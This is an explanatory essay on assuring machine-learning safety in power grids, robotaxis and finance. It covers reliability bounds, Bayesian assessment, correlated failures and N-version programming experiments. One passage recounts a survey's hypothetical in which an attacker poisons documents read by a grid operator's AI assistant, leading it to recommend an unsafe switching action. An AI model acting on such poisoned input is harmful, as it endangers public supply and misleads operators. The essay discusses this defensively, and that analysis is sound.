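# Safety assurance for machine learning in critical infrastructure: why reliability tests miss strategic and cascading failures

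## Machine learning in power grids, transport and finance, and what assurance means

Critical infrastructure means systems whose disruption would seriously harm public safety, the economy, national security or essential services. It includes power grids, transport networks, financial markets, water supply, communications and healthcare. Operators of these systems increasingly rely on machine learning, which is software whose behaviour comes from patterns in data instead of rules an engineer wrote. Assurance means confidence, justified by evidence and argument, that a machine learning system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

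Much of the evidence comes from reliability tests, in which an engineer runs the model on a sample of inputs, counts the failures and infers how often the model will fail in service. These tests usually cover one component at a time under typical conditions, whereas blackouts and market crashes involve many components at once and sometimes a person who wants the failure to happen.

### Present use in the three sectors

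A power grid must match supply to demand almost exactly at every moment, so its operators depend on forecasts. *AI in the Power Sector*, a collection of trade reporting from Utility Dive, describes how utilities already use deep learning, a form of machine learning built on many-layered neural networks, to predict demand (the "load") and the weather. Weather forecasts matter more as wind and solar supply more of the power. In survey data from L.E.K. Consulting's *AI Breaks Out*, 62% of utilities use AI to forecast demand, and 53% use it to monitor equipment and predict when parts will need repair. These figures count companies and don't measure how heavily control rooms rely on the output. That reliance can be considerable, because operators schedule power stations against the load forecast, and a forecast that is too low on a cold evening leaves too few stations running.

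Grid operators also check what would happen if a line or generator went out of service, which engineers call contingency screening. Simulating each loss on its own is manageable, but a grid with 10,000 elements has about 50 million possible pairs of losses. A learned model can pick out the few pairs that need a full simulation. If it misses a dangerous pair, nobody simulates that pair, and the danger may go unnoticed.

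The research firm Verdantix's *Market Insight* on grid operations finds that utilities are quickly adopting machine learning for forecasting and planning, but that its use in real-time autonomous control is still limited for security, regulatory and operational reasons. Regulators are still working out how widely utilities use AI. On September 17, 2026, the New York Public Service Commission ordered electric, gas and water utilities to file an inventory of every AI use in their operations within 60 days. According to Utility Dive, the commission's concerns included misconfiguration, cyberattack, "functional brittleness" and hallucination, the tendency of some models to produce confident falsehoods.

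Learned systems already drive cars without a person at the controls. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, reached 14 cities in September 2026 (Compton 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). Its fleet numbered roughly 4,000 cars in October. The company reportedly wants 20,000 by the end of 2027 (Stumpf 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*). In California, it provided 1,528,823 driverless rides in September, or about 51,000 a day, according to state data (Hubbard 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). Transport operators also use learned models to coordinate traffic flows and predict disruptions (HSToday, *AI in Critical Infrastructure*).

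Financial firms use learned models to score credit applicants, flag suspicious payments and predict prices. Britain has unusually good figures on AI use because the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) have surveyed firms four times. The share of firms using AI rose from 58% in 2022 to 75% in 2024, according to the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024). It reached 86% in the 2026 survey, according to Jakubowski's *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption* (2026).

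Firms use AI widely but delegate little to it. According to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese news report that draws on the *Financial Times*, 80% of the surveyed firms have deployed AI agents, but only 2% give them a high degree of autonomy. Fewer than one in ten expect agents to execute trades within the next year. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades by itself. Conventional trading algorithms, however, have placed orders automatically for decades, and they can use price predictions from a learned model.

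In the same survey, third parties provided 53% of the AI systems that firms rated as highly material, Wraight (2026) reported in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*. Three suppliers accounted for 79% of the cloud and computing relationships that firms named. Only 24% of firms said they understood these outside systems in depth, and 81% relied mainly on assurances from the supplier, 凤凰网 reported. The percentages are approximate because the data were self-reported and about 100 firms completed the whole questionnaire. Even so, a bank that relies on an outside supplier may have test results for a model whose inner workings and update schedule the supplier controls.

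### Advice, action and general-purpose agents

A load forecaster provides advice, while a driving system acts directly, as do fraud models that block card payments before anyone reviews them. This difference matters for assurance because a person who reviews advice can, in principle, catch an error before it does harm.

Machine learning systems also differ in breadth. A narrow predictor turns one kind of input into one kind of output, such as weather readings into tomorrow's demand. General-purpose AI, including large language models, can read many kinds of information and work on tasks its developers never listed. When such a system also uses tools and carries out steps by itself, people call it an agent. A narrow predictor is easier to test because engineers know what a correct output looks like and can often measure the error afterwards. For an agent that reads documents, writes code and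 sends commands, even listing the possible inputs is hard.

Human review can also provide less protection than an organisation chart suggests. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on AI security in critical infrastructure from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, describes a hypothetical case. A transmission operator buys an AI assistant that reads engineering manuals, incident tickets, notes on the grid's layout and vendor advisories. An attacker corrupts one of those sources. During an emergency, the assistant recommends a plausible but unsafe switching action, and a tired operator with little time accepts it because it fits the procedure. Although the assistant's formal role was only to advise, its output determined what happened, and testing it on clean documents would not have revealed the danger.

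Financial regulators expect software to make more decisions. In *The Mills Review*, the FCA describes firms moving from systems that recommend actions to systems that take them, and expects the risk to shift from harm within one firm towards harm across the whole financial system.

In *Load-Bearing*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) argue that the United States is adopting AI faster than it can protect against the new risks. They compare the present with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet and exposed themselves to cyber threats they still struggle to contain. They also describe a mutual dependence, in which AI is becoming essential to managing the grid while the data centres behind it need the grid's electricity, along with water and telecommunications. As AI displaces staff, fewer people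 will be able to step in during a failure or go back to the old way of working. Pendleton et al. therefore want their remedies in place before reversal becomes too expensive.

How much harm a failed model can do depends on the sector and on what else fails with it. To show the stakes, Pendleton and colleagues contrast a bank, where a failed model might cause an unneeded fraud alert, with an electric or water utility, where a failed control system might cut off supply. The contrast is fair for one model at one bank, but it is less convincing where many banks buy from the same few suppliers, because a faulty update could then disrupt payments or distort risk calculations at several banks on the same day.

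### Reliability, safety, security and resilience

Reliability is the ability to perform a required function under stated conditions for a stated time. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report by an expert committee of the US National Academies, defines safety risk as a function of how often harm occurs and how severe it is, and calls a system safe when that risk is below the level society tolerates. Security is protection against people who mean to interfere. Resilience is the ability to absorb a disturbance, keep essential services going and recover, often by switching to a fallback, a simpler or safer mode for when the normal function cannot be trusted.

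A load forecaster that stays within its permitted error for 99.9% of the hours in a year is reliable by most standards, but it can still be unsafe or insecure, and the control room that uses it can lack resilience. The remaining 0.1% is just under nine hours. If those hours all fall in one night of extreme cold, and the forecast is so low that the operator starts too few power stations, customers lose their heating and the forecaster is unsafe for this use. It is insecure if it accepts readings from weather stations without checking where they came from, because anyone who can alter the readings can change the forecast. The arrangement also lacks resilience if the control room has retired its older forecasting method and has nothing to switch to.

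Safety engineers have long known that averages are not enough, and they set stricter demands where a failure would do more harm. Functional safety standards use a scale of safety integrity levels from 1 to 4. In the National Academies committee's example, traffic lights at a junction could require level 1, while the flight controls of a fly-by-wire aircraft would need level 4. This tradition has an impressive record. At the 2022 fatality risk for commercial jets, a person could fly every day for about 25,000 years before meeting a fatal accident. But the committee cautions that a safety case, the structured argument engineers use to justify a system, depends on the system working in surroundings similar to those its designers considered.

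### Failure probability and the operational profile

A little notation makes that condition exact. The operational profile, written Q, is the probability distribution of the inputs that a system meets in use. Let f(x) equal 1 if the model fails on input x and 0 if it succeeds. The failure probability, meaning the chance of failure on one randomly drawn demand, is then

p = Σ Q(x) · f(x),

where the sum runs over all possible inputs. For systems that run continuously, engineers state a rate per hour or per mile instead. Either way the number belongs to a model and its surroundings together. The model determines f, and the world determines Q.

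A model might fail on 1 in 10,000 demands in ordinary weather and on 1 in 20 during storms. If storms make up 1% of the test data, the measured failure probability is 0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.05, or about 0.0006. In a season when storms make up 10% of demands, the failure probability rises to 0.90 × 0.0001 + 0.10 × 0.05, or about 0.0051. The model fails more than eight times as often, even though it is unchanged. This is distribution shift, a difference between the inputs a model receives in use and those used in training or testing.

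The size of a shift limits how much it can raise the failure probability, but the limit gives little reassurance. Let T be the distribution of the test inputs, and let d be the largest difference between the probabilities that T and Q assign to any one set of inputs. The failure probability in use can exceed the one under test by at most d. In the storm example d is 0.09, so an engineer who knew only the test result and the size of the shift could guarantee only that the failure probability in use is below about 0.091, some 150 times the measured figure. If an attacker chooses the inputs, d can come close to 1, which makes the bound almost useless. The bound also assumes that the failure probability under test is known exactly, and estimating it from a finite sample raises further difficulties.

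### Failures that involve more than one component

A common-cause failure occurs when several components fail together because of one shared fault, input, supplier or condition. For example, UK Finance, the trade body for British banks, notes that an attack on a common provider or a precautionary shutdown of a shared service could disrupt many firms at once. This could happen even if each firm's own system had passed every test.

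In a cascading failure, one failure raises the chance of the next. When a heavily loaded power line disconnects, its current moves to neighbouring lines, which may then overload and disconnect even if nothing was wrong with them.

A strategic failure occurs because an attacker, a market participant or a model adapts its behavior to the system or its tests. For example, a thief might try small payments on a stolen card until some get past the bank's fraud model, then repeat the pattern that worked. A test on last year's fraud cannot include a pattern the thief developed to get past this year's model.

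These mechanisms can combine in a single event, and Thapa and colleagues built their survey around such combinations. They sort the risks into five dimensions. Capability emergence covers what AI newly allows attackers and defenders to do, and infiltration pathways are the data, models and suppliers through which a compromise enters. Cross-system propagation is the spread of a failure from one system to others. Control authority concerns who or what actually determines the outcome under stress, and response capacity is an organisation's ability to detect, contain and recover from the failure. All five apply to the hypothetical case of the grid assistant, so a label such as "data poisoning" describes only how that failure begins.

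Of the 226 sources that Thapa and colleagues coded, 157 bear on new attack and defence capabilities and only 23 on propagation between systems, with some sources counted under more than one dimension. They attribute the gap to the difficulty of observing AI-related cascades and validating claims about them, and they warn that the counts do not measure how often incidents happen. The small number therefore does not show whether cascades are rare or common, and much of the argument about them has to rest on known mechanisms and on cases from older kinds of automation. The survey also concentrates on general-purpose AI, whereas many of the models used in grids are narrow forecasters. This makes little difference to the risk from shared suppliers, because two utilities that buy the same narrow forecaster also share its faults.

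A good test record for one component does not show how likely many components are to fail together. Suppose each car in a fleet of 4,000 has a 1 in 1,000 chance of stopping in the road on a given day. If the cars fail independently, about four stop on a typical day, and a day with 20 stopped cars would be rarer than one in a million. If every stop instead comes from a fault in something all the cars share, no cars stop on 999 days out of 1,000, and all 4,000 stop on the remaining day. Both fleets average four stopped cars a day, and the test record of any single car would look the same in either.

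## What a statistical reliability test can show

A long record without failures supports a specific numerical claim about a system's reliability, though usually a weaker one than people expect. The strength of the claim depends mainly on the number of trials, and for a system that has never failed, this relationship takes a few lines to derive.

### The zero-failure bound

Suppose a system fails with the same probability p on every test, and the result of one test has no bearing on the next. It passes a single test with probability 1 − p, so it passes n tests in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. If p is large, a long run of passes would take a lot of luck. Engineers usually rule out any value of p that would give the clean record less than a 5% chance. The largest value they cannot rule out satisfies

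(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, and therefore

p ≈ 3/n.

If a system passes 3,000 tests without failure, an engineer can claim with 95% confidence that it fails at most once in 1,000 demands. Making the same claim with 99% confidence takes about 4,600 tests without failure. At 95% confidence, the required number of tests rises to about 4,700 if one test fails and about 6,300 if two fail.

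The 95% means that if the failure probability were above the bound, a record of this length with no failures would occur at most 5% of the time. It does not mean that the system has a 95% chance of meeting the bound, because that probability also depends on what was believed about the system before the test.

The bound is practical for many purposes. A safety system at integrity level 4 that acts only on demand, such as one that shuts down a reactor, must fail on fewer than 1 in 10,000 demands, and 30,000 tests without a failure would support that. Testing becomes less practical when failures must be rarer still.

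### Road deaths and the robotaxi record

Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied this reasoning to self-driving cars in 2016. The death rate on American roads was 1.09 per 100 million miles driven in 2013, and dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles. A company would have to drive that far without a single death to show, at 95% confidence, that its cars were no deadlier than human drivers. A test fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour, would need twelve and a half years. One death would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles.

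Commercial service has since covered distances that no test programme could. Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. The company reports that they had 82% fewer injury crashes than average human drivers would have had over the same distance on the same kinds of streets, and 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or a death.

These percentages rest on very different numbers of crashes. The injury figure implies about 183 Waymo crashes, against roughly 1,020 expected of human drivers. Chance could move a count of 183 by about 15% either way, which hardly affects the comparison. The figure for serious injuries and deaths implies three crashes, against about 58. Even the highest rate consistent with three crashes, at 95% confidence, is only about a seventh of the human rate, so the claim that Waymo's cars are in fewer serious crashes is well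 supported.

Waymo's record does not support a claim about deaths alone. Average American drivers would have about three deaths in 271.3 million miles, so even a record with no deaths would barely be enough to show that Waymo matches them. If none of Waymo's three worst crashes was fatal, the upper bound is 1.1 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. If one was fatal, the bound rises to 1.7. The comparison is also rough, because the national rate counts deaths on every kind of road, while Waymo counts its own vehicles in crashes on city streets.

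Researchers outside the company have also found lower crash rates. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an Insurance Institute for Highway Safety study, used crashes from July 2021 to December 2024. Federal rules then required operators to report even trivial contacts, whereas human drivers leave many crashes unreported. The researchers therefore read each incident's description and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. About 22% of 736 incidents involving several companies met that standard or might have. On this count, Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas and ran into the back of other vehicles 91% less often.

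The study compared 50 million driverless miles with 222 billion human ones. According to Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026), Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, though the sample there was small. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) reported that the injury crash rate across all four cities was 81% lower, very close to Waymo's own figure.

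The choice of comparison can matter a lot. In San Francisco, Waymo reports a 90% reduction in injury crashes. That figure covers a different kind of crash and a longer period than the institute's 35%, but the benchmarks also differ. Waymo weights the human crash rate towards the districts where its cars drive most, and crowded districts have more crashes. Teoh and colleagues compared the cars with human drivers across the whole urban area, which may make the cars look less safe than they are.

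Both sets of figures leave out freeways, where human drivers have 22% of their police-reported crashes, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) noted. None of the cities has much snow. Robotaxis also often travel empty, with nobody inside to injure. Hubbard found that Waymo's cars now carry no passenger for nearly half their miles in California. This probably makes the injury rate misleadingly low, but it cannot explain most of the gap, because crashes that set off an airbag in any vehicle are also down 82%. Waymo is the only operator that publishes its driverless mileage in useful detail, so outsiders cannot calculate comparable rates for other companies' cars.

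Waymo uses a safety case to judge, before each release, whether its cars are safe enough. It does not offer the crash record as proof of this. A crash record can only come after the public has shared the road with the software.

### Failure rates too low to test for

One death per 100 million miles is a loose target by aviation standards. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers software that may have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a 10-hour mission. A system at that limit would run for about 10 billion hours, on average, before it failed. Testing one unit until it failed would therefore take about 1.14 million years. Testing 10,000 units at once would still take 114 years, and Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, thought that budgets would rarely allow more than ten units. These estimates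 cover only the wait for a single failure, and the zero-failure bound would require three times as much testing.

As engineers fix a program's bugs, its failure rate falls. A reliability growth model extrapolates from that improvement to predict how reliable the program will become. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment, in which the chance of failure per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 as engineers removed the first few bugs. Flight software that handles ten inputs a second needs a failure probability below about 3 in 10^15 per input. On the fitted trend, the engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach that level, and finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years because it would cause failures so rarely.

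There is an exception for systems that decide rarely and can be tested quickly. The expected test time equals the time each test takes, multiplied by the number of decisions in a mission and divided by the permitted chance of failure. If every test takes a tenth of a second, the same one-in-a-billion target gives these times:

| How often the system decides | Expected test time |
|---|---|
| 10 times a second | 1.14 million years |
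| Once a minute | 1,900 years |
| Once an hour | 31.7 years |
| Once a day | 1.32 years |
| Once a month | 16 days |

Butler and Finelli warned that a system that decides slowly is often slow to test too, because each decision takes a lot of computing. Someone also has to work out the right answer for every test, which can take longer than running it.

A day-ahead load forecaster runs quickly and decides only once a day, but the number of days with recorded weather and demand limits how much it can be tested. Ten years of records contain about 3,650 days, and if the forecaster had failed on none of them, the upper bound on its failure rate would be about 1 in 1,200 days. Faster computers would not improve that bound. An engineer could generate artificial days, but then the result would depend on how well those days resembled real ones.

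Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached the same limit by asking what a clean record implies about the future. Suppose an engineer begins with no opinion about the failure rate and treats every value as equally plausible. After t₀ hours without failure, the chance of another t hours without failure is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

Past operation without failure supports predictions over much shorter periods, but very little beyond that. A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has a 99% chance of lasting another 10, but only an even chance of lasting another 1,000. For the chance of failure in the next 10 hours to fall to one in a billion, the system must already have run for about 10 billion hours, which is also Butler and Finelli's figure.

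An engineer could avoid the limit by starting with a more favourable opinion of the system. For extreme targets, though, that opinion would have to be almost as strong as the conclusion, and would need its own evidence. *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) revisited the subject about twenty years after its two authors first raised it. The limit still applied to learned systems in 2020, when *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues) used it as the starting point for self-driving cars.

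### Conservative Bayesian inference

Assessors usually know something before a test begins. They may have checked a simple emergency-braking system line by line, or have records from similar products. Bayesian inference combines this knowledge with the test results. The assessor first states a prior, a probability distribution over the possible failure rates, and then updates it as results come in. But nobody can justify a complete distribution. An assessor might defend the statement "I am 90% confident that the target has been met", but not a precise curve over every possible rate. With few or no failures in the data, the arbitrary parts of the curve can determine the result.

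Conservative Bayesian inference avoids the arbitrary parts of a full prior by requiring only a partial one. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) applies the method to road deaths. The assessor states only a confidence θ that the death rate per mile is no higher than an engineering goal ε. The claim to be tested is weaker than the goal: the rate is at most b. In the paper's example, b is the rate for human drivers, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and ε is a hundred times lower.

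Infinitely many complete priors agree with that one statement, so the method uses the one that leaves the least confidence in the claim after the test. If the test produces no failures, that prior puts all of its probability on two rates. It puts θ on ε, the highest rate that meets the car's goal, because a car with a lower rate would be more likely to produce the clean record. It puts the remaining 1 − θ on a rate just above b, because this is the rate most likely to produce a clean record among those that make the claim false.

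Bayes' theorem then gives the lowest confidence the assessor can be left with after n miles without a death:

c = θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − b)^n].

An assessor who starts out 90% confident that a car meets the goal (θ = 0.9) needs 69 million miles without a death to become 95% confident, a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's distance. A car that just meets the goal would get through that distance without a death 99% of the time, and a car slightly worse than human drivers would do so 47% of the time. Weighted by 0.9 and 0.1, these probabilities come to about 0.893 and 0.047, and the first is 95% of the total. An assessor who starts out only 10% confident needs 476 million miles, and one who starts at even odds needs about 273 million, almost the same as the RAND figure.

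The reduction in testing is justified only if the 90% confidence is, and it is bold to be 90% sure, before any road test, that a car is a hundred times safer than human drivers. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this confidence could rest on a simple safety subsystem that stops the car when the learned part misbehaves, since engineers can verify such a subsystem by older methods but cannot yet verify the learned part. No amount of driving without failures will support a claim stricter than ε, because the assessor gave no reason to believe the car is safer than that.

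A prior that is conservative for one reliability claim may not be conservative for another. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) worked out the worst prior for assessing whether software would handle its next m demands correctly. It differs from the prior that minimises confidence in a bound on the failure rate, so an assessor who has done a conservative analysis for one claim must do a new one for the other.

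### When more clean tests lower confidence

All the calculations so far assume that tests are independent. To account for an assessor's doubt about this assumption, Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, added one more unknown to the model, the chance that a failure is immediately followed by another. The tests are independent if this chance equals the ordinary failure probability, and failures cluster if it is higher.

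Failures can cluster for ordinary reasons. A sudden change in road conditions can lead a car to make several mistakes in a row. One error can corrupt a program's memory and cause another. Many systems also handle some ranges of inputs badly, and the environment may keep producing those inputs for some time once it starts.

Clustering also changes what a clean record means. In the extreme case every test gives the same result as the one before, so a run of successes will continue however poor the system is. If the assessor gives probability φ to clustering of this kind, the worst case adds a third possibility to the formula above: a system with failure rate b whose tests all agree. It passes n tests with probability 1 − b, whatever n is. The lowest justified confidence becomes

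c = θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + φ(1 − b) + (1 − θ − φ)(1 − b)^n].

In one of Salako and Zhao's examples, the assessor starts out 75% confident that a system fails at most once in 100,000 demands, and wants to show that it fails at most once in 10,000. If the assessor also gives clustering a 5% chance, confidence rises from 75% to about 90% after 40,000 failure-free tests, then falls to 85% at 100,000 tests and 43% at 300,000.

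In some cases, a few isolated failures would leave an assessor more confident in a system than none, because they show that the test can detect failures. A system that only just met its goal would be expected to fail about three times in 300,000 tests. If the system being tested never fails, the assessor has to consider that the tests may have been too easy, or that whoever checked the answers may have overlooked errors.

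Confidence levels off instead of falling if the assessor has reason to think the system might contain no faults, because a perfect system would produce a clean record of any length. Salako and Zhao give the example of a nuclear protection system simple enough to be perfect. They do not extend this to self-driving car software, which relies on imperfect learned components to perform a complicated task.

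The 43% figure depends on a worst-case prior that few people hold, so it is the least confidence the evidence could justify, not a best estimate. But even for a less pessimistic assessor, running more of the same tests eventually becomes less useful than checking that the tests are hard enough and that somebody would notice a failure.

### Vague logs, staged deployment and new versions

Operating logs often record that a failure occurred but not what kind. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied a monitor that checks a car's planned movements and either allows them or intervenes. It can fail by intervening for no reason or by missing a danger. If the monitor never failed, the lack of detail about failure types made no difference to the confidence an assessor could claim.

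In one example, an assessor has reached 95% confidence in a monitor, then sees one failure and wants to know how much more failure-free operation would restore that confidence. The amount is finite if the log records only that a failure occurred. If the log also records the type of failure, an assessor with the same weak prior beliefs may never regain that confidence. On the most sceptical interpretation, a good monitor would almost never make that type of error, so this monitor must be a bad one. The amount becomes finite again if the assessor can justify a minimum rate for each type of error.

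Few engineers would permanently abandon a monitor because of such an extreme prior. The result matters because it shows that an assessor who reads a vague log as cautiously as possible can still end up too confident, since the missing detail might have raised doubts.

Staged deployment relies on the fact that past operation supports short predictions better than long ones. In a method that Bishop and colleagues call "confidence bootstrapping", an operator begins on a small scale, where a bad system can do only limited harm. Clean operation supports a prediction of further clean operation over a limited horizon, and the operator can expand as evidence accumulates. By the simple formula above, a fleet with 50 million clean miles has about a 91% chance of completing another 5 million clean miles. The early stages still carry risk, and the method works less well if each expansion takes the cars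 into a city unlike the last.

New versions raise a similar problem, since a strict assessor would discard the old record with each update. Zhao, Salako and colleagues treat the failure rates before and after a change as separate unknowns. The assessor states how likely it is that the new rate is no higher than the old one, and how much the old miles count towards the new version depends on this belief. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues have since extended the approach. For ordinary software, an engineer can sometimes justify the belief by showing that a change affected only one function. But retraining a neural network can alter its response to every input, and it may perform worse in rare conditions even if its average performance improves.

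### Assumptions behind the numbers

Every figure in these calculations depends on four assumptions: the trials are independent, the system does not change, the test inputs represent those in use, and somebody recognises each failure. The correlated-test model relaxes only the first, and the two-version model relaxes only the second. Retraining and distribution shift make all four harder to justify.

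Trials are not fully independent because difficult conditions tend to last. A year contains 8,760 hourly load forecasts, and if the model failed on none, the bound would be about 0.03%. But suppose weather patterns last three days and the model either handles a whole pattern or fails throughout it. The year then contains only about 122 independent trials, and the bound rises to 2.5%. Retraining has a similar effect across a fleet of cars. When every car receives the same update, they all share any fault in it, so their miles are not separate trials of that fault.

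The requirement that the system stay unchanged is even harder to meet. Waymo's total rose from about 50 million driverless miles at the end of 2024 to 271.3 million in June 2026, or roughly 12 million a month. If a company drove at that pace, replaced its software monthly and counted only the current version's miles, a month without a death would support an upper bound of about 24 deaths per 100 million miles, more than 20 times the human rate. Zhao and colleagues defend a constant rate as a first approximation where a fixed safety subsystem catches most errors, but they add that changes to the learned part also change which errors the subsystem has to catch. Distribution shift can break the assumption of a constant rate even without an update, as the stormy season did in the earlier example.

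When test inputs differ from those in use, the size of the shift, d, has to be added to the bound on the failure rate, so n tests without a failure guarantee only a rate of at most 3/n + d. If d is 0.01, no amount of testing can bring that bound below 1%. Retraining can also make a test set less representative. Developers naturally retrain a model on the cases it failed, and if they then run the same tests again, a pass may show only that the model has learned those cases.

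Every unnoticed failure is also counted as a success in these formulas. If checks catch only half of all failures, the bound doubles from 3/n to 6/n. Some failures are hard to establish even with complete records. When a car's monitor intervenes and no accident follows, analysts have to use simulation to reconstruct what would have happened without the intervention. Distribution shift can bring new kinds of failure that the existing checks were not built to catch. Retraining can make gaps in detection permanent. For example, if a bank's fraud model passes a fraudulent payment that no customer ever reports, the bank's records will list the payment as legitimate. The next version of the model is trained on those records, and a test that uses them will mark it correct for passing the same kind of fraud.

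## Common-cause failure: why copies and similar models fail together

When engineers cannot show by testing that one component is reliable enough, they often install several and combine their outputs by voting. Three mediocre components can form a very reliable system if they fail independently, but voting may add little if they tend to fail on the same inputs. Engineers can rarely tell from tests which is the case.

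### Voting with independent failures

Suppose three components receive the same input, each fails on it with probability p, and the system follows the majority. The system fails when at least two components fail. If failures are independent, each of the three possible pairs fails with probability p². Adding up the pairs counts a triple failure three times instead of once, so the formula subtracts the surplus:

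P = 3p² − 2p³ ≈ 3p².

Three components that each fail once in 1,000 demands make a system that fails about 3 times in a million.

The formula suits hardware that wears out, because separate parts rarely wear out at the same moment, but it does not suit design faults. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini explain in *Modelling software design diversity* (2001) that copying a component also copies its design faults, so an input that triggers a fault in one copy triggers it in all of them. Software does not wear out, and all its failures come from design faults.

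Even a small overlap can dominate the risk. Let β be the share of each component's failures that strike all three together. Then

P ≈ βp + 3(1 − β)²p².

If p is 0.001 and β is 1%, the first term is 10 in a million and the second is about 3 in a million. More than three-quarters of the system's failures then come from 1% of the component failures.

Testing is a poor way to measure that overlap. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (Butler and Finelli, 1991), an earlier version of their paper on test times, describes programs that each fail about once in 100,000 hours. If three of them failed independently, two would fail together about 3 times in 10 billion hours. Suppose two actually fail together once in 10 million hours. In 100 years of testing, the three programs would fail about 26 times, and there is a 92% chance that no two would fail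 together. An engineer who saw no joint failures and assumed independence would underestimate the system's failure rate by a factor of more than 300.

In another of Butler and Finelli's examples, three programs run once a second and each fails once in a million runs. If the failures are independent, the system has about a one in 100 million chance of failing in any given hour. Without that assumption, the same figures allow any chance from zero to about one in 100. They concluded that experiments can disprove independence among fairly unreliable programs but cannot establish it among very reliable ones, whose coincident failures are too rare to observe.

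### The Knight and Leveson experiment

In N-version programming, separate teams write programs from the same specification, and a voter compares the outputs. Its supporters hoped that separate teams would make different mistakes. Knight and Leveson tested this hope directly in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two American universities each write their own version of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 random tests, and each got a different set so that the tests would not filter out the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a trusted reference program.

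Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs. If the programs had failed independently, about 127 inputs would have caused two or more of them to fail. The actual number was 1,255, including two inputs that each caused eight programs to fail. This was about 100 standard deviations above the prediction, when 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% confidence level.

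About half of the faults appeared in more than one program, and these were mistakes that competent people make. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. The two methods are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but a computer's limited precision makes them disagree in borderline cases. Three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is zero or 180 degrees, and other programmers checked for only one of these. Students who were 3,000 miles apart and had never met made the same mistakes.

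Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, the leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students rejected the result. They argued that the programmers had followed no prescribed development method and had tested too little, that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults, and that the problem was too small for the designs to differ much. They also said their own experiments had not found the same dependence.

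In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their programs were better than their critics'. Their average failure rate was 0.07%, against 27% in one UCLA study, although that study may have used unusually hard test cases. The UCLA experiment the critics relied on most had counted identical faults but never tested whether programs failed on the same inputs, which can happen even when their faults differ. A NASA-led team that included one of the critics had since examined 20 programs from four universities and also rejected the assumption that programs fail independently.

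The critics were right that the programs were short and that students wrote them, and Knight and Leveson had acknowledged that the result might not extend to other applications. But nobody had shown that a stricter process reduces coincident failures, so the objection was a conjecture. Voting still helped in the experiment. Majority voting among groups of three of the 27 programs cut the average failure rate from 0.0007 to 0.00004, a factor of nearly 20. If the programs had failed independently, voting would have cut it by a factor of more than 600.

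### Inputs that are hard for everyone

A year before the journal paper on the experiment, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) explained in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* why programs written separately can fail together. They considered all the programs that qualified programmers might write for a given specification, and defined θ(x) as the proportion of those programs that fail on input x. θ is near zero for easy inputs and larger for hard ones.

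Two programs drawn at random both fail on a particular input x with probability θ(x)². Averaging over the inputs that occur in use gives the probability of joint failure:

E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

The first term is the prediction under independence, and the second is the variance of difficulty across inputs. A variance cannot be negative, so on average the programs fail together at least as often as they would if their failures were independent. The two rates are equal only if every input is equally hard.

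Suppose 1% of inputs each cause 10% of programs to fail, and the rest cause no failures. The average failure rate is 0.01 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000. If failures were independent, two programs would fail together on one input in a million. The true rate is 0.01 × 0.1², or one in 10,000, which is 100 times higher. This is because the first program's failure shows that the input is a hard one, which raises the second program's chance of failing from 0.1% to 10%.

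In this example, a majority vote of three programs fails about 2.8 times in 10,000 demands, compared with 10 times for a single program, and five programs would fail even less often. But voting only protects against errors that most of the voters avoid. If an input defeats 60% of programs, a majority vote of three fails on it 65% of the time, and adding more voters pushes that figure towards 100%.

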